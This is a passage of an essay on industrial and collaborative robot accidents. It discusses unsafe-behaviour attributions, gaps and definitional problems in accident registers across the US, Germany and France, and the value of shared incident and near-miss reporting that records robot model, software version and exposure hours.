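Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the 369 Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour and traced much of that behaviour to haste, fatigue and heavy workloads. They then examined three companies' risk assessments, which listed 70 hazards in total but did not cover workers' psychology or job stress. At two of the companies, people worked within 2 metres of an unfenced robot.

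Lee and colleagues' conclusion that risk assessments should include such pressures is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the large number of accidents suggests. They mostly infer the haste and fatigue from the type of accident, and all three assessments came from large electronics manufacturers. Attributing an accident to "unsafe behaviour" can also obscure a design fault. If stopping the arm properly takes five minutes and clearing a jam takes ten seconds, the design gives workers a reason to clear the jam without stopping the arm.

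In *Analyse de Risques en Robotique*, Fage and Salotti (2020) sorted French robot accidents by what kept the operator from understanding the situation, and found three recurring obstacles. Such findings help an integrator more than advice to be more careful, because they can lead to design changes, such as a light that shows whether an arm is stopped or waiting.

### Harm without an accident

Accident registers do not record some effects of working with robots, such as the stress and isolation that EU-OSHA warns of. An assembler who used to lift housings with a colleague may now work the whole shift alone with a robot arm that sets her pace, and no insurer will receive a claim unless she becomes ill.

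Robots can also improve the work. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study in which exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. An average for all robots is a poor guide to conditions at one station, so the employer should ask workers about pace, control over the order of tasks and time spent alone, both before the robot arrives and some months later.

### Why nobody can calculate a reliable rate

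By 2017, NIOSH researchers had identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to EHS Today. Layne's later study covered two more years but found only 41. Different definitions of a robot could explain much of the gap. Layne searched by keyword because the register had no separate code for robots, and he believes he missed some deaths.

Keyword searches also return false matches. Suresh and colleagues read 2,399 claims to find 1,076 relevant ones. *Accident Search Results*, from the American workplace safety regulator OSHA, lists an employee's death from natural causes under the keyword "robot".

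Other accidents never enter the data. The severe-injury reports cover 32 of 54 US states and territories, as *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* explains. They don't cover Michigan, where six of the 41 deaths in Layne's study occurred. The Ohio system leaves out most very large employers because they tend to insure themselves. It also misses injuries to workers who don't file claims for fear of retaliation. In Germany, DGUV encodes the details of only about 6.7% of reportable accidents for the industrial insurers. At that rate, about two of every 30 reported robot accidents would enter the detailed statistics.

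Even a complete count of accidents would not give an accident rate without data on the hours people spend near robots. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think that better safety standards may have contributed, but they couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* reports that the number of industrial robots in US factories grew by 10% in 2022, but this doesn't measure exposure, since robots can run with nobody nearby. In the European survey, 10% of industrial respondents reported using cobots, but that figure doesn't include their hours of use.

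The records contain almost nothing about AI components. Suresh and colleagues coded whether each robot was mobile, caged and powered, but had no category for its software. Their source texts were one to three sentences long. If the station's camera failed to detect the assembler's hand, the claim would probably record only that the robot struck her.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 events between people and humanoid robots into 12 types, including 13 events caused by perception errors and 18 falls onto a person. The share of each type depends on how the events were collected, so the list is better used as a set of situations to test than as an estimate of how common each type is at work.

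### Shared incident reporting

Sanders and colleagues call for more structured and detailed accident reports, and Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number. Layne reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the register of deaths, was considering a separate code for robots. For a station with AI components, a useful report would also need to include the software version, what the sensors detected in the seconds before the accident, and whether anyone had retrained a component since the last test.

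France has run a shared accident database since the 1980s. Safety engineers from the regional health insurance funds investigate fatal, serious or otherwise instructive accidents and enter an account of each, with the preventive measures they recommend. By 2002, it contained accounts of 17,643 accidents. Dei Svaldi and Charpentier stress that it isn't a statistical database, because it doesn't include every accident. But a good description is more useful than a precise total to an integrator looking for hazards that the risk analysis missed.

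Records of near misses would be even more useful, because near misses are more common and nobody has to get hurt. Companies usually don't share these records. Outsiders learned of the alleged warnings at Figure AI, for example, only because a former employee sued.

Companies can object that a shared report might expose trade secrets or be used against them in court. The American register of deaths already omits brand names and other proprietary information to address the first concern. This protects manufacturers, but it also hides when the same model has hurt people in several factories. A better compromise would be to remove the employer's name and keep the robot's model and software version. Manufacturers would still object, but with less justification, because buyers need that information.

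A second objection is that honest companies would look worse than careless ones, because a factory that reports every near miss would seem more dangerous than one that reports none. The operator of the database should therefore not rank companies by number of reports, and should accept anonymous reports from workers who fear retaliation.

Records of robotic surgery show what a larger reporting system can provide. Winfield and colleagues cite a review of 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013, which included 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths in more than 1.75 million procedures. That is about eight reported deaths per 100,000 procedures. The robot didn't necessarily cause them, and hospitals may have left some unreported, but knowing the number of procedures at least makes it possible to calculate a rate. A shared system for workplace robots could do the same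 if each participating company reported the hours its robots ran with people inside the shared space, which the station's sensors can record.
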